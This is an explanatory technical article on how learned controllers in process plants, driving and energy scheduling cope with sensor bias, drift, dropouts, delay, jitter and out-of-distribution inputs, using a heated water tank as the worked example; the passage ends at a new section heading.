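# AI controllers under sensor faults and delay in industrial control, autonomous driving and energy scheduling

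## The control loop and where its data can go wrong

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical process near a desired condition by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is a reactor, a car or a power network. For most of the history of control, engineers wrote the adjustment rule themselves, as a formula or a list of conditions. A learned controller gets some or all of its rule from training on data or in simulation. Learned controllers now adjust process equipment, steer cars and schedule battery charging.

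Every controller depends on data that can be wrong, late, missing, or unlike anything it was trained on. A water tank with an electric heater shows how this can happen.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose the water should stay at 60 °C. That target is the set-point, the value at which the controller should hold the measured quantity. A thermometer measures the water's temperature, a cable or network carries the reading to the controller, the controller calculates how much power the heater needs, and the heater runs at that power. The temperature changes, and the next reading starts the cycle again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the same parts: sensors, controller hardware, the communication between them, and actuators (valves, breakers, switches, motors or, here, the heater), which act on the plant.

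One step is easy to overlook. The thermometer measures the water at a single spot, while the controller may need the average temperature of the tank, or the temperature of the heating element, which goes on giving off heat after the power drops. The quantities that determine what the plant does next make up its state, and most practical systems cannot measure all of them, as IEEE's *Control Systems*, an overview from the engineering association, points out. The controller has to estimate the rest. The classic tool is the Kalman filter of 1960, which uses a model of the plant to predict the state and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. For a single temperature:

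new estimate = prediction + L × (reading − prediction)

The weight L is between 0 and 1, and is smaller for a noisier sensor. For linear systems with random errors that follow a bell curve, no other linear method gives an estimate with less variance. A thermometer that always reads 3 degrees low breaks the assumption of random errors and makes the estimate too low.

Then comes the choice of command. The most common conventional rule is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which starts from the error e, the set-point minus the reading:

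command = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, explains what each term in a PID controller does. The proportional term reduces the error but may not eliminate it, the integral term keeps growing until the error is zero, and the derivative term responds to where the error is heading. The formula uses the temperature reading rather than the true temperature.

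### Four kinds of learned controller

Trained components can replace different parts of this cycle. The most direct approach replaces the PID formula with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program issues commands, receives a score for their effect on the plant, and adjusts its parameters to improve its total score. The result is a policy, a function from observations to commands. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemical process whose state consists of a temperature and a concentration. The command "high coolant" lowers the temperature with a probability of 90% and, because of some disturbance, leaves it unchanged with a probability of 10%. Training looks for the policy with the smallest expected total penalty over the whole run, where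 each step's penalty might count the distance from the set-point and the energy used. Training requires a plant or a simulator to practise on, but nobody has to write down the plant's equations.

A driving model learns mostly from recordings. It is trained to predict, from camera images and other sensor data, what the human driver did next or the path the car took. While it learns from recordings alone, its training data never show the consequences of its own steering. Some designs use a single network to turn sensor data into commands. Others split the work into perception, prediction, planning and low-level control. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes this split for a delivery drone. In the split design, state estimation is usually learned too, so an error can enter before the system chooses a command.

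The energy scheduler joins a learned forecast to an optimiser, a conventional program that searches for the cheapest plan within stated limits. Take a building with a battery. The learned part forecasts demand and the price of electricity for each of the next 24 hours. The optimiser then chooses how much to charge or discharge in each hour so as to minimise

sum over the hours of: forecast price × (forecast demand + charging power)

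while the stored energy stays between empty and full and the total draw stays within the capacity of the grid connection. The scheduler carries out the first hour of the plan, reads the meters and plans again. The draw stays within capacity in the plan, but in the building it does so only as far as the demand forecast was right. Bloor and colleagues place such scheduling one layer above the loops that hold set-points, and they describe reinforcement learning as another way of doing the same job.

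The newest arrangement puts a language model, a program trained to produce text, above an existing control system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes it as a slow supervisor over a fast controller. The controller runs at intervals of milliseconds, while the language model picks new set-points, limits or operating modes every few seconds or minutes, and each choice stays in force until the next. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version for process plants in which a separate program checks each proposal before it reaches the plant. For the tank, the model might read in the maintenance log that the heating element is failing and propose 55 °C instead of 60, while the PID loop would still control the heating. Some researchers have given the language model a more direct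 role. *From Detection to Action* (2026) mentions a design in which the model receives the sensor readings at every step and outputs a thermostat or fan setting.

### Wrong readings

A sensor fault is a departure of the measurement from the true value. One equation covers three kinds:

reading = gain × true value + offset + random error

In a healthy thermometer, the gain is 1, the offset is 0 and the random error is small. Noise is the random error, which differs from one reading to the next. For water at 60 °C, the readings might be 59.8, 60.3 and 59.9. Bias is a consistent error from a wrong gain, a wrong offset or both, as when the thermometer always reads 3 degrees low. Drift is a slow change in the gain or the offset. If a healthy thermometer's offset falls by 0.1 degrees a week, it will read 3 degrees low after 30 weeks. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor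 Networks* (2019) makes the same distinctions. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that a bias can also result from earlier drift, so whether an error is labelled bias or drift may depend on when the record begins.

When the sensor reads 3 °C low, the integral term in the PID controller keeps adding power until the reading equals the set-point of 60 °C. The water is then at 63 °C, but the controller calculates an error of exactly zero.

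A stuck reading stays constant while the true value changes. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which sets out a vocabulary of faults for building ventilation, lists this fault as "freeze". According to *Tureis* (2026), a work on smart-home sensors, the stuck value can lie inside or outside the normal operating range. For the tank, the effect depends heavily on the exact value. If the thermometer sticks at 58 °C, the measured error stays at 2 degrees, so the integral term keeps growing and the heater goes to full power and stays there. If it sticks at 60 °C, the heater holds whatever power it had, and the water temperature slowly follows that of the room.

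In a dropout, the sensor delivers no value, either briefly or permanently; a loose cable can cause this. The controller still needs an input, which usually comes from ordinary software between it and the sensor. If that software repeats the last good value, the controller in effect receives a stuck reading. If it writes a zero, the controller receives 0 °C and turns the heating to full.

The terms for sensor faults are not settled. Aircraft measure the angle of the airflow with small vanes, which can stick, and their airspeed with a Pitot tube, which ice or rain can clog. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) models both faults as "drift", but for the vanes it uses the word to mean a constant bias. Bias and drift are worth distinguishing because a fixed offset and a slow change leave different traces in the data.

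### Late, irregular and lost messages

A correct reading can still do harm if it is old. Delay is the time between a measurement and the moment a command based on it takes effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) splits it into observation delay, where the controller receives the plant's state from some steps earlier, and action delay, where the plant responds to a command from some steps earlier. In the tank, the thermometer's metal sheath takes perhaps 20 seconds to warm through and the heating element takes another 40 to pass its heat to the water, so the total delay is about a minute.

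Delay causes problems because the controller issues new commands before the effects of earlier ones show up in its readings. For example, a controller reads 55 °C and orders more heat. Ten seconds later the reading is still 55 °C because none of that heat has shown up yet, so the controller orders more. If the delay is long enough, the resulting temperature swings can grow instead of dying out. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state and command are enough to predict what happens next. This assumption fails under delay because the outcome also depends on commands still in transit, and a policy that receives only the latest reading lacks that information.

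Jitter is variation in the time between readings. For example, readings due every 10 seconds might arrive after 7 seconds and then after 14. Even if each value is accurate, the controller can miscalculate the rate of change. If the water warms by 0.7 degrees over the 14 seconds, the true rate is 0.05 degrees a second. A controller that uses a 10-second interval computes 0.07, so its derivative term responds to a rise that is 40% too steep.

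A lost message is sent but never received, for example because an overloaded network switch discards it. If a sensor reading is lost on its way to the controller, it leaves the same gap as a dropout, even though the sensor works. If a command is lost on its way to the heater, the heater keeps running on the previous one. Du and Chan treat a failed call to a supervising language model the same way, leaving the old set-point in force.

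### Inputs unlike the training data

Data can also cause trouble for a learned controller when neither the sensor nor the communication network has a fault. The training distribution is the set of situations in the training data, together with how often each one occurs. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike that data. For example, a neural network might be trained on the tank in winter, when the water flowing in is always between 5 and 10 °C, and then used in July, when the inflow is at 22 °C. The thermometer on the inlet pipe is right and its reading arrives on time, but the neural network was trained on no similar examples, so its command is an extrapolation.

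Sinha and colleagues say there is no generally agreed, precise definition of how much data must differ from the training set to count as out of distribution. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks in its 2024 guidance on machine learning whether the data come from a different distribution than the training set did. Strictly speaking, this criterion applies to whole populations of data, and a population can meet it even when no single input looks strange. ISO (2025), a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women that then serves a group which is 80% male. Sinha and colleagues also suggest asking where a particular model is competent. On that view, a model can fail on a rare input even when the two distributions are identical, because the training set was finite and happened to contain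 few similar cases. For a controller that has to act on each reading, the question of competence seems more useful.

Sensor faults and out-of-distribution inputs only partly overlap. A thermometer stuck at 400 °C gives the network an input far outside its training data, but one that reads 57 °C when the water is at 60 °C gives it a value like those it was trained on.

### Two senses of "unstable"

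Control engineers call a loop stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. In closed-loop instability, the controller's own corrections make deviations grow. Suppose the tank's temperature is off its set-point, and each minute the controller moves it back by K times the deviation. This leaves (1 − K) times the old deviation. With K = 0.5, a deviation of 1 degree shrinks to 0.5 and then to 0.25. With K = 2.5, it goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. The heater soon reaches its limits, and the water swings between too hot and too cold.

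In machine learning, stability more often refers to the decisions themselves. EASA calls a model stable if small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output. Formally, inputs closer together than some δ must give outputs closer together than some ε. The ISO draft defines stability more strictly, as invariant output under specified perturbations. That suits a classifier, but a tank controller whose command never varied with the temperature would be useless. Neural networks can fail EASA's test. Tran and Xiang (2020) note in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that even slight perturbations of the input can produce unexpected and incorrect outputs. Du and Chan point out that language models can also give different answers to identical prompts, a problem EASA's formula leaves out. For the same data, a model might propose a set-point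 of 58 °C on one call and 62 °C on the next. Decisions that change erratically, or stop making sense as the data degrade, are unstable in this looser sense.

Either kind of instability can occur without the other. The rule with K = 2.5 is smooth, since a small change in the reading always produces a proportionate change in the command, yet deviations in the loop still grow. Conversely, a heater command that jumps between 20% and 80% every second will barely change the temperature of a 5,000-litre tank, although similar jumps in a steering command would affect a car's motion much more. Both kinds matter in what follows, and "closed-loop instability" always means growing deviations.

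The tank at 63 °C was stable in both senses, with a steady temperature and a steady command, but the temperature was wrong. Its controller was a plain PID loop. Because conventional controllers also act on false readings, a learned controller's failure on bad data is weak evidence of what learning adds or removes until it is compared with what a conventional controller would have done with the same data.

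An engineer can work out the effect of a 3-degree bias from the PID formula, but a large neural network has no such formula to read. Tran and Xiang also stress that the behaviour of the whole loop depends on the network and the plant together. According to Bloor and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee closed-loop stability or ensure that the measured value settles exactly on the set-point, both of which process engineers expect. However, a policy can take in many measurements at once, and its designers can include noisy and late data in the training, which helps with the faults they anticipated. Under other faults, the commands may still look ordinary while the water is at the wrong temperature.

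## Late and irregular data

Delay is the easiest of these faults to work through by hand, because a loop with a single number in it is enough to show the damage. The tank's controller moved the temperature back each minute by K times the deviation. Suppose it does the same with a reading that is d minutes old. With x for the deviation and k for the gain, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

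Control engineers call such a plant an integrator, because it keeps the sum of everything the commands have added. (A real tank also loses heat to the room. This one does not.)

### How delay makes a loop unstable

The loop is stable for k between 0 and 2·sin(π/(2(2d+1))), with the angle in radians. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one sample, about 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten. A gain of 0.8 is therefore safe with no delay or one sample of delay, and unsafe with two. Let the water be 1 degree too warm for some time before the controller starts:

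| Minute | No delay | One minute | Two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.76 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.56 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.08 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 2.15 |

After one minute the water is only 0.2 degrees from its target in all three cases. With a two-minute delay, the controller then receives two more old readings of 1 degree above target and lowers the temperature by another 0.8 degrees for each. The first reading below target arrives in minute 4, when the water is 1.56 degrees too cold. The swings then grow, with the next peaks at 2.15 and −3.20 degrees. With a one-minute delay the water also swings, but the peaks shrink from −0.76 to 0.55 to −0.38 degrees.

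At the limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so they can be written as x(t) = cos(θt), where θ is the angle they advance each step. The change in x over one step is −2·sin(θ/2)·cos(θt + θ/2 − π/2), and the controller's correction is −k·cos(θt − θd). The two are equal at every step if k = 2·sin(θ/2) and θ/2 − π/2 = −θd. The second condition gives θ = π/(2d+1), and substituting this into the first gives the formula for the limit.

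Irregular readings can do more harm than their average age suggests. Suppose a reading gets through only every third minute and the software repeats it in between. The controller then works with data that are 0, 1 and 2 minutes old in turn. Their average age is one minute, and a constant delay of one minute was harmless at k = 0.8. But the controller now subtracts 0.8 of the same deviation three times, which leaves 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4 times the original deviation. After three more minutes, the deviation has grown to 1.96 times the original.

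The simplest fix is a lower gain. With k = 0.3 the loop tolerates delays of up to four minutes, but even when data arrive without delay it takes seven minutes to remove nine-tenths of a deviation, compared with two minutes at k = 0.8. Controllers that use distant measurements to damp oscillations across a whole power network face the same trade-off. Alves Neto notes that even small delays can destabilise an otherwise stable system. The harder the controller corrects, the shorter the delay needed to do so.

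### The delayed decision problem

A neural network has no single gain that an engineer can turn down. Training can make it more cautious, but the larger question is what information it needs. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, give the usual formal version of the delay problem. At time t the plant is in state s(t), but the policy receives s(t−τ), the state τ steps earlier, and chooses a command a(t) from that. The next state and the score for this step still depend on s(t) and a(t).

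A policy whose only input is the last sensor reading cannot account for control actions taken since then. For example, if two tanks both last reported 55 °C, and the heater has since run at full power in one and stayed off in the other, the policy must treat them alike even though they need different commands.

The commands sent since the last reading fill the gap. For the integrator, with u for the command,

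x(t) = x(t−d) + u(t−d) + … + u(t−1)

so a controller that remembers its last d commands can calculate the present deviation exactly and correct that. With d = 2 and k = 0.8, its first command is −0.8. A minute later the reading is still 1 degree, but the controller adds the −0.8, gets 0.2 and orders −0.16. The deviation goes from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04, as if there were no delay, and the upper limit for k is 2 again.

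For other plants the sum becomes a more complicated function, which a network can learn if its input contains the same items. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, write this augmented state as

(s(t−Δ), a(t−Δ), a(t−Δ+1), …, a(t−1))

where Δ is a constant, known delay. Ordinary reinforcement learning works on the augmented state, and the best policy for it is also the best policy for the delayed problem.

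That policy can still do worse than one with fresh data. If cold water enters the tank after the last reading, neither the reading nor the list of commands reflects it. This matters for judging experiments because most use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with no random disturbances of its own, in which algorithms learn to make jointed figures run or hop. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026) point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* that delay in theory doesn't affect MuJoCo's tasks. They therefore added 5% noise to the commands.

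The augmented state also grows with the delay. HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure in MuJoCo, has a state of 17 numbers and takes commands of 6 numbers, so the input has 47 numbers at a delay of five steps and 137 at twenty. The number of possible inputs grows much faster. A heater with ten power levels has 100,000 possible command histories over five steps, and each can occur with any sensor reading. Training has to cover enough of these combinations for the policy to generalise.

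The delay also has to match the one the designer assumed. Suppose the integrator controller compensates for a two-minute delay, again with k = 0.8, but correct readings suddenly start arriving on time. The controller then adds its last two commands to a reading that already includes their effect. This makes the loop unstable, with swings that grow by about 2% a minute.

### When delays can be added together

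Lee and colleagues add inference delay, the time spent calculating the command, to observation delay and action delay (which they call execution delay). They treat only the sum of the three as relevant to the decision. In the integrator, a reading one minute old and a heater that responds one minute late give the same equation as a reading two minutes old. The time from camera to steering command in a car also counts towards the sum, as does the time a language model takes to produce its answer. If the controller works in fixed steps, the designer should round up the total once, as Wikman and colleagues do. Three delays of 0.4 steps add up to 1.2, which rounds up to two steps, whereas rounding each delay separately would give three.

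Constant delays in a single loop can be added into one total, but this fails when sensors have different delays. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car whose fastest sensor detects an obstacle while data from the others are still on the way. Delaying the fast reading to match the rest would lose the early warning. A long calculation delays commands, and it also makes them less frequent if the controller cannot start on a new reading until it has finished with the last.

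When delays vary, a time stamp shows how old a reading is, but the controller must choose its command before it knows the execution delay. Wikman and colleagues still add all three parts of the delay, and treat the sum as a random number that the controller cannot know in advance.

### Random delays, lost commands and scrambled order

When the delay is random, the number of commands sent since the last reading changes from step to step, so the augmented state has no fixed length. If commands can also arrive late or get lost, the list of commands in that state may not match what the plant received.

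*Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect of such discrepancies inside two published controllers. Both use a world model, a network trained to predict how the plant will respond to commands. TD-MPC2 tries out many sequences of future commands in its model, picks the best and sends only the first command. If commands arrive late, the plant follows a different sequence from the one the controller evaluated. DreamerV3 updates a running estimate of the plant's state from its previous command and the new reading. If it orders 80% heating but the message is lost and the heater stays at 20%, the water cools, and the update pairs that cooling with a command for strong heating. The estimate of the tank's state is then wrong even though the thermometer is right.

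Readings can also arrive out of order. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the reading from step 3 arrives at step 4 and the reading from step 2 arrives at step 5. If each reading contains the full state, the controller can drop the older one. If it contains only part of the state, the older reading may still be useful. For example, calculating how fast something is warming takes at least two thermometer readings in the right order. Karamzade and colleagues show that in this case the past commands alone no longer compensate for the delay, because the controller must also track which readings are missing. Lee and colleagues found that policies scored lower and learned less stably when they used readings in order of arrival rather than order of measurement, more so as the delays became more random.

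### What it costs to ignore delay

All the experiments in this section ran in simulation, most of them with jointed figures or robot arms. None involved a process plant, car or power network. Wikman and colleagues replayed delays recorded on real Wi-Fi connections. Wen and colleagues replayed measured network delays and also ran the controller and actuator as separate programs that exchanged messages. The experiments compared learned controllers with each other, so they don't show how a conventional controller designed for the same delay would have performed.

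Lee and colleagues drew delays at random from one step up to a maximum of 5, 10 or 20 steps. They trained each algorithm five times, for a million steps each time. Their baseline was SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On HalfCheetah, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the shortest maximum delay is a quarter of a second. SAC scores 8,608 on this task without delay, and random commands score −285.

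| Method on HalfCheetah | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the delay | −280 | −279 | −265 |
| DC/AC, with an augmented state | 2,562 | 1,825 | 861 |
| Delayed SAC, predicting the present state | 4,569 | 2,564 | 1,378 |
| Waiting for the longest delay | 5,584 | 4,810 | 3,727 |

SAC learned essentially nothing. This result somewhat overstates the effect of stale data, because this version of SAC also took no action at steps without a new reading. In Wikman and colleagues' test with delays recorded in a university library, SAC scored 3,325 on a newer version of the same task.

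Those policies trained with the delay present, whereas Wen and colleagues tested how delay affects a controller trained without it. On Walker, a simulated walking figure, TD-MPC2 scored 965 with no delay and 603, 306 and 194 with commands one, two and three steps late. Across three simulated figures, it kept 31% of its undelayed score under random delays, 22% when delays came in bursts and 23% when messages were lost. They also replayed one fixed series of commands with different delays. The score over the next ten steps still fell, so some of the loss comes purely from good commands arriving at the wrong moment.

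The effect of delay depends heavily on the task. Karamzade and colleagues trained a policy to control a simulated robot arm in runs of 50 steps. The policy treated its latest camera image as current. Its success rate at reaching for a target was 100% with delays of up to five steps and 25% with delays of about twenty. It closed a drawer successfully almost every time, even with the long delays.

### Predicting the present state

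With an augmented state, the policy has to infer the plant's current state itself. The alternative is to train a separate model to predict it. The model takes the last reading and the first command sent after it, and predicts the next state. It repeats this step with each prediction and the next command until it reaches the present. The policy then acts on the final prediction as if it were a fresh reading.

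Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. Delayed SAC, which works this way, beat the augmented-state method at every delay in the HalfCheetah table, but it lost most of its advantage by twenty steps. On Humanoid, whose state has 376 numbers, it scored 419 with delays of up to five steps, against 3,228 for SAC without delay and 2,798 for DC/AC. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) also found that both approaches struggled at a delay of five steps. It suggests that the size of the input space limited the augmented-state method and that accumulated error limited the predictor.

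Karamzade and colleagues extended prediction to readings that arrive in any order. Their controller, built on DreamerV3, goes through the recent past one step at a time, correcting its estimate with the reading for that step if it has arrived and otherwise relying on the model's prediction. When a late reading arrives, the controller returns to the step it belongs to and recalculates everything after it. With delays between 0 and 10 steps, the controller scored 4,985 on HalfCheetah, against 1,960 for a version that received the same readings as one undifferentiated stack. On Hopper, a one-legged figure, the stack version did better with delays of up to 20 steps, scoring 2,982 against 1,714. The recalculation also takes longer as the maximum delay grows.

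### Treating every delay as the worst case

Lee and colleagues propose holding every reading until it reaches the same age. If no reading ever takes more than ten steps to arrive, the controller uses each one exactly ten steps after it was measured. All readings are then equally old and in order, so any method for constant delay applies. The team used BPQL, an algorithm that gives the policy the augmented state but scores commands using the plant's original, smaller state during training. On HalfCheetah, the results were at least as good as with a truly constant delay, with scores of 4,810 and 4,282 respectively at ten steps.

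A controller that always waits for the longest delay leaves fresh data unused. Wikman and colleagues object that most delays on a real network are far shorter than the longest, but such a controller acts with the longest delay at every step. Their Wi-Fi test partly supports this objection. With the library's delays, BPQL with waiting scored 3,209 on HalfCheetah and 939 on Humanoid, slightly less than SAC, which ignored the delay (3,325 and 955). Waiting was clearly better on the other three tasks, including Ant, where it scored 2,423 against SAC's 168.

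The method also needs a true upper bound on the delay, which an ordinary network may not have. When Wikman and colleagues gave the waiting algorithms a shorter bound that the delays sometimes exceeded, they scored higher on some tasks but did worse or behaved unexpectedly on others.

### Preparing for several delays at once

Wikman and colleagues' alternative, ACDA, postpones part of the decision until the delay is known. For each reading, the controller sends a table of commands to a small program next to the actuator. The first row holds the commands to use if the message arrives one step after the reading, the second row those for two steps, and so on. When the message arrives, the program measures the delay on its own clock and selects the matching row. It carries out the first command in that row, then continues along the row until a newer message arrives.

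To fill in a row, the controller has to predict the state the plant will be in by then, which depends on earlier commands that may still be in transit. ACDA assumes that those commands had the same delay as the one the row is for. This assumption is reasonable when network congestion lasts for a while, but poor when the delay changes suddenly.

On HalfCheetah with the recorded library delays, ACDA scored 8,369, twice the score of the next best method. It was best in all but one combination of task and delay pattern. In these comparisons, the other methods were set to assume the worst-case delay. When the researchers also let them assume shorter delays, ACDA was best in 15 of 25 combinations.

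Wen and colleagues got much of the same benefit without new training. TD-MPC2 already plans several commands ahead, so they sent the whole plan each time and let the actuator keep following it when the next message was late. The controller then kept 78% of its undelayed score under random delay, up from 31%, and 94% when messages arrived out of order, up from 36%. For DreamerV3, they had the actuator report which command it had actually applied. This recovered 13% to 19% of the undelayed score under random delay, loss and reordering, but brought no useful improvement at a fixed delay of two steps.

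Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DECHRL*, estimate the distribution of delays from the controller's own experience, with no prior knowledge of it. So far they have shown this only in grid worlds, which are simple games with discrete moves, and even there the designer has to specify a maximum delay.

### Training with hindsight

SAC trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good a command is. Training shifts the actor towards commands with high estimates. Only the actor runs on the plant, so the critic can use information that will not be available there.

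López and Cruz use recordings of training runs to deal with delay. If the delay is four steps, the state at step 10 arrives only at step 14, but the recording of the finished run contains it. They pair each command in the recording with the state the plant was actually in, and train the critic on these pairs. The actor still receives only the delayed state, but it learns from the critic's more accurate evaluations and needs no extra memory or computation in use.

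They tested the idea on DelayBench, a set of eight simulated control tasks with fixed delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. For each delay, they trained every algorithm 20 times and tested each policy in 20 runs. A summary score averages performance over the whole range of delays, where 0 means no better than random commands and 1 means the best recorded result at every delay. Hindsight raised SAC's score from 0.18 to 0.63 on Pendulum and from 0.03 to 0.24 on HalfCheetah, but lowered it slightly on Reacher, from 0.51 to 0.49. At 16 steps, Hindsight too struggled to learn.

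López and Cruz consider the improvement comparable to what SAC gains from a list of past commands. That holds on HalfCheetah, where the list gives 0.19, but not on Reacher, where it gives 0.86. The best results mostly came from combining hindsight with one of the older methods. This makes sense because better scoring in training doesn't give the actor information it lacks when it acts.

Results also sometimes differ between benchmarks. When balancing a pole on a cart, SAC with a prediction of the present state scored 0.02 on DelayBench, close to complete failure. Lee and colleagues' version of SAC with prediction scored 964 with delays of up to five steps, the same as SAC without delay. The two teams used different versions of the task, different kinds of delay and different predictor designs. Alves Neto lists standard benchmarks among the field's unmet needs, and a gap this large supports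 his view.

### Delays outside the training range

For the integrator, a formula gives the delay at which a particular gain fails. Proofs exist for some learned controllers, but most of what researchers know about how much delay trained policies tolerate comes from testing them.

Some designs cannot accept delays longer than those they were built for. DC/AC's input holds a fixed number of past commands, so Karamzade and colleagues could not have run it beyond its training range. ACDA discards any message that arrives later than the last row of its table allows. The actuator then uses up the stored row and repeats its final command for as long as the gap lasts, and that command looks normal from outside.

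Tests on "unseen" delays are often easier than they sound. Karamzade and colleagues trained a controller with delays of 0 to 20 steps, then tested it with delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and close to 10. It did well in all three tests, but none used a delay longer than the longest in training. In a harder test, they trained the controller without delay and switched on the step-by-step correction only during testing, with delays of up to 10 steps. Compared with training with delay, the score fell by about half to 2,642 on HalfCheetah and hardly changed on Humanoid.

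Wen and colleagues' results for Walker give the clearest picture of what specialising does. They trained versions of TD-MPC2 under three conditions and ran each at several fixed delays:

| Trained with | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 965 | 603 | 306 | 194 |
| Always 2 steps | 118 | 373 | 512 | 379 |
| Random delay | 896 | 812 | 558 | 337 |

The controller trained with a two-step delay lost a quarter of its score when the delay was three steps and more than three-quarters when there was no delay. The integrator had the same problem with early data, but this controller learned its delay compensation in training. A controller trained with random delays avoided most of that loss and scored slightly higher than the first one even at a delay of exactly two steps.

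Combining remedies can also make performance worse. Sending the whole plan to the actuator had helped the version trained without delay cope with random delays and lost messages. But when Wen and colleagues did the same with the version trained at a two-step delay, its score at that delay fell from 512 to 39. They think the controller was most likely compensating for the same delay twice.

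## Wrong measurements in industrial process control

Remedies for delay don't correct a reading that was wrong when the sensor took it, because such a reading can arrive on time, in order and within its usual range. The harm from a wrong reading depends first on how sharply the policy's output changes with the reading.

### From measurement error to command error

Suppose that, near the current reading, the command changes by at most L units per unit change in the reading, where L is the policy's local sensitivity. An error e in the reading then changes the command by at most L·|e|. A proportional controller has the same sensitivity everywhere, but a neural network may barely respond to a small change at 55 °C and respond strongly to one at 59 °C, so each value of L applies only near one reading.

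The loop then feeds the effect back. For the integrator from the last section, without delay,

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·(x(t) + e(t))

and L is simply k. Let e be random noise with standard deviation σ, independent from minute to minute. The variance v of the temperature settles where v = (1 − k)²·v + k²σ², which gives v = σ²·k/(2 − k). With σ = 0.5 degrees, a flat and a steep policy compare as follows:

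| | Flat, k = 0.2 | Steep, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the commands | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation of the temperature | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Minutes to remove nine-tenths of a real deviation | 11 | 2 |

The steep policy's commands vary five times as much under the same noise, which wears out valves in a real plant, but the policy also corrects real deviations much faster.

A constant error behaves differently. The temperature stops changing only when x + e = 0, so the thermometer that reads 3 degrees low again leaves the water 3 degrees too warm, whatever the value of k. After five minutes the flat policy has covered 2 of those 3 degrees and the steep one practically all of them. So L·|e| limits the error in a single command, but it doesn't say where the plant ends up. (In a tank that loses heat to the room, a flat proportional policy does reduce the effect of a bias,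 but it also corrects real disturbances less.)

### Four faults, with and without memory

Some policies receive only the current readings. Others have memory, either because their input includes past readings and commands or because they are recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next.

Memory helps most with noise. Averaging the last four readings halves the standard deviation of the noise, but it also delays the measurement by 1.5 minutes, which lowers the integrator's upper limit on k from 2 to about 1.17. Memory can also amplify noise when past readings are used to calculate a rate of change. If the tank's thermometer has noise of 0.3 degrees and gives a reading every 10 seconds, a rate calculated from two readings has an error of about 0.04 degrees a second, while the water itself may be warming at 0.05. This matters for the design in *Control-Informed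 Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which builds a PID layer into a neural policy. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) objects that this design cannot adapt its internal structure to limit the amplification.

A policy that sees only the current readings cannot detect sensor bias. A policy with memory could detect a sudden bias, because the water cannot cool by 3 degrees between two readings, but it would have difficulty detecting a drift of 0.1 degrees a week.

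If the thermometer sticks at 58 °C, the memoryless policy with k = 0.8 commands 1.6 degrees of warming every minute until the fault ends, and after ten minutes the water is 16 degrees hotter. A policy that has a record of its past commands has evidence of a fault, because ten commands to heat the water have not changed the reading. It will use this evidence only if doing so improved its performance in training.

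When a reading is missing, repeating the last value has the same effect as a stuck sensor, but the effect of inserting a zero depends on whether it is added before or after the readings are standardised. Neural networks usually receive standardised readings, which the software calculates by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average is 60 °C and the standard deviation is 2 °C, a zero inserted before this step reaches the network as −30, far outside anything in its training. A zero inserted afterwards represents 60 °C, which is this tank's set-point, so the network receives an ordinary value that calls for neither heating nor cooling.

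The clearest measurements of how much memory helps a controller during a sensor dropout come from robotics. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), a simulated robot defends a goal in air hockey while puck tracking cuts out. Without an interruption, a recurrent policy saved 99.6% of shots and a memoryless one saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond interruption, these rates fell to 96.9% and 33.3%. Erasing the recurrent policy's memory at the start of each interruption cut its save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%. But a puck moves predictably for 400 milliseconds, whereas temperature readings may be missing for hours, during which the inflow can change several times.

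### Training against the worst case

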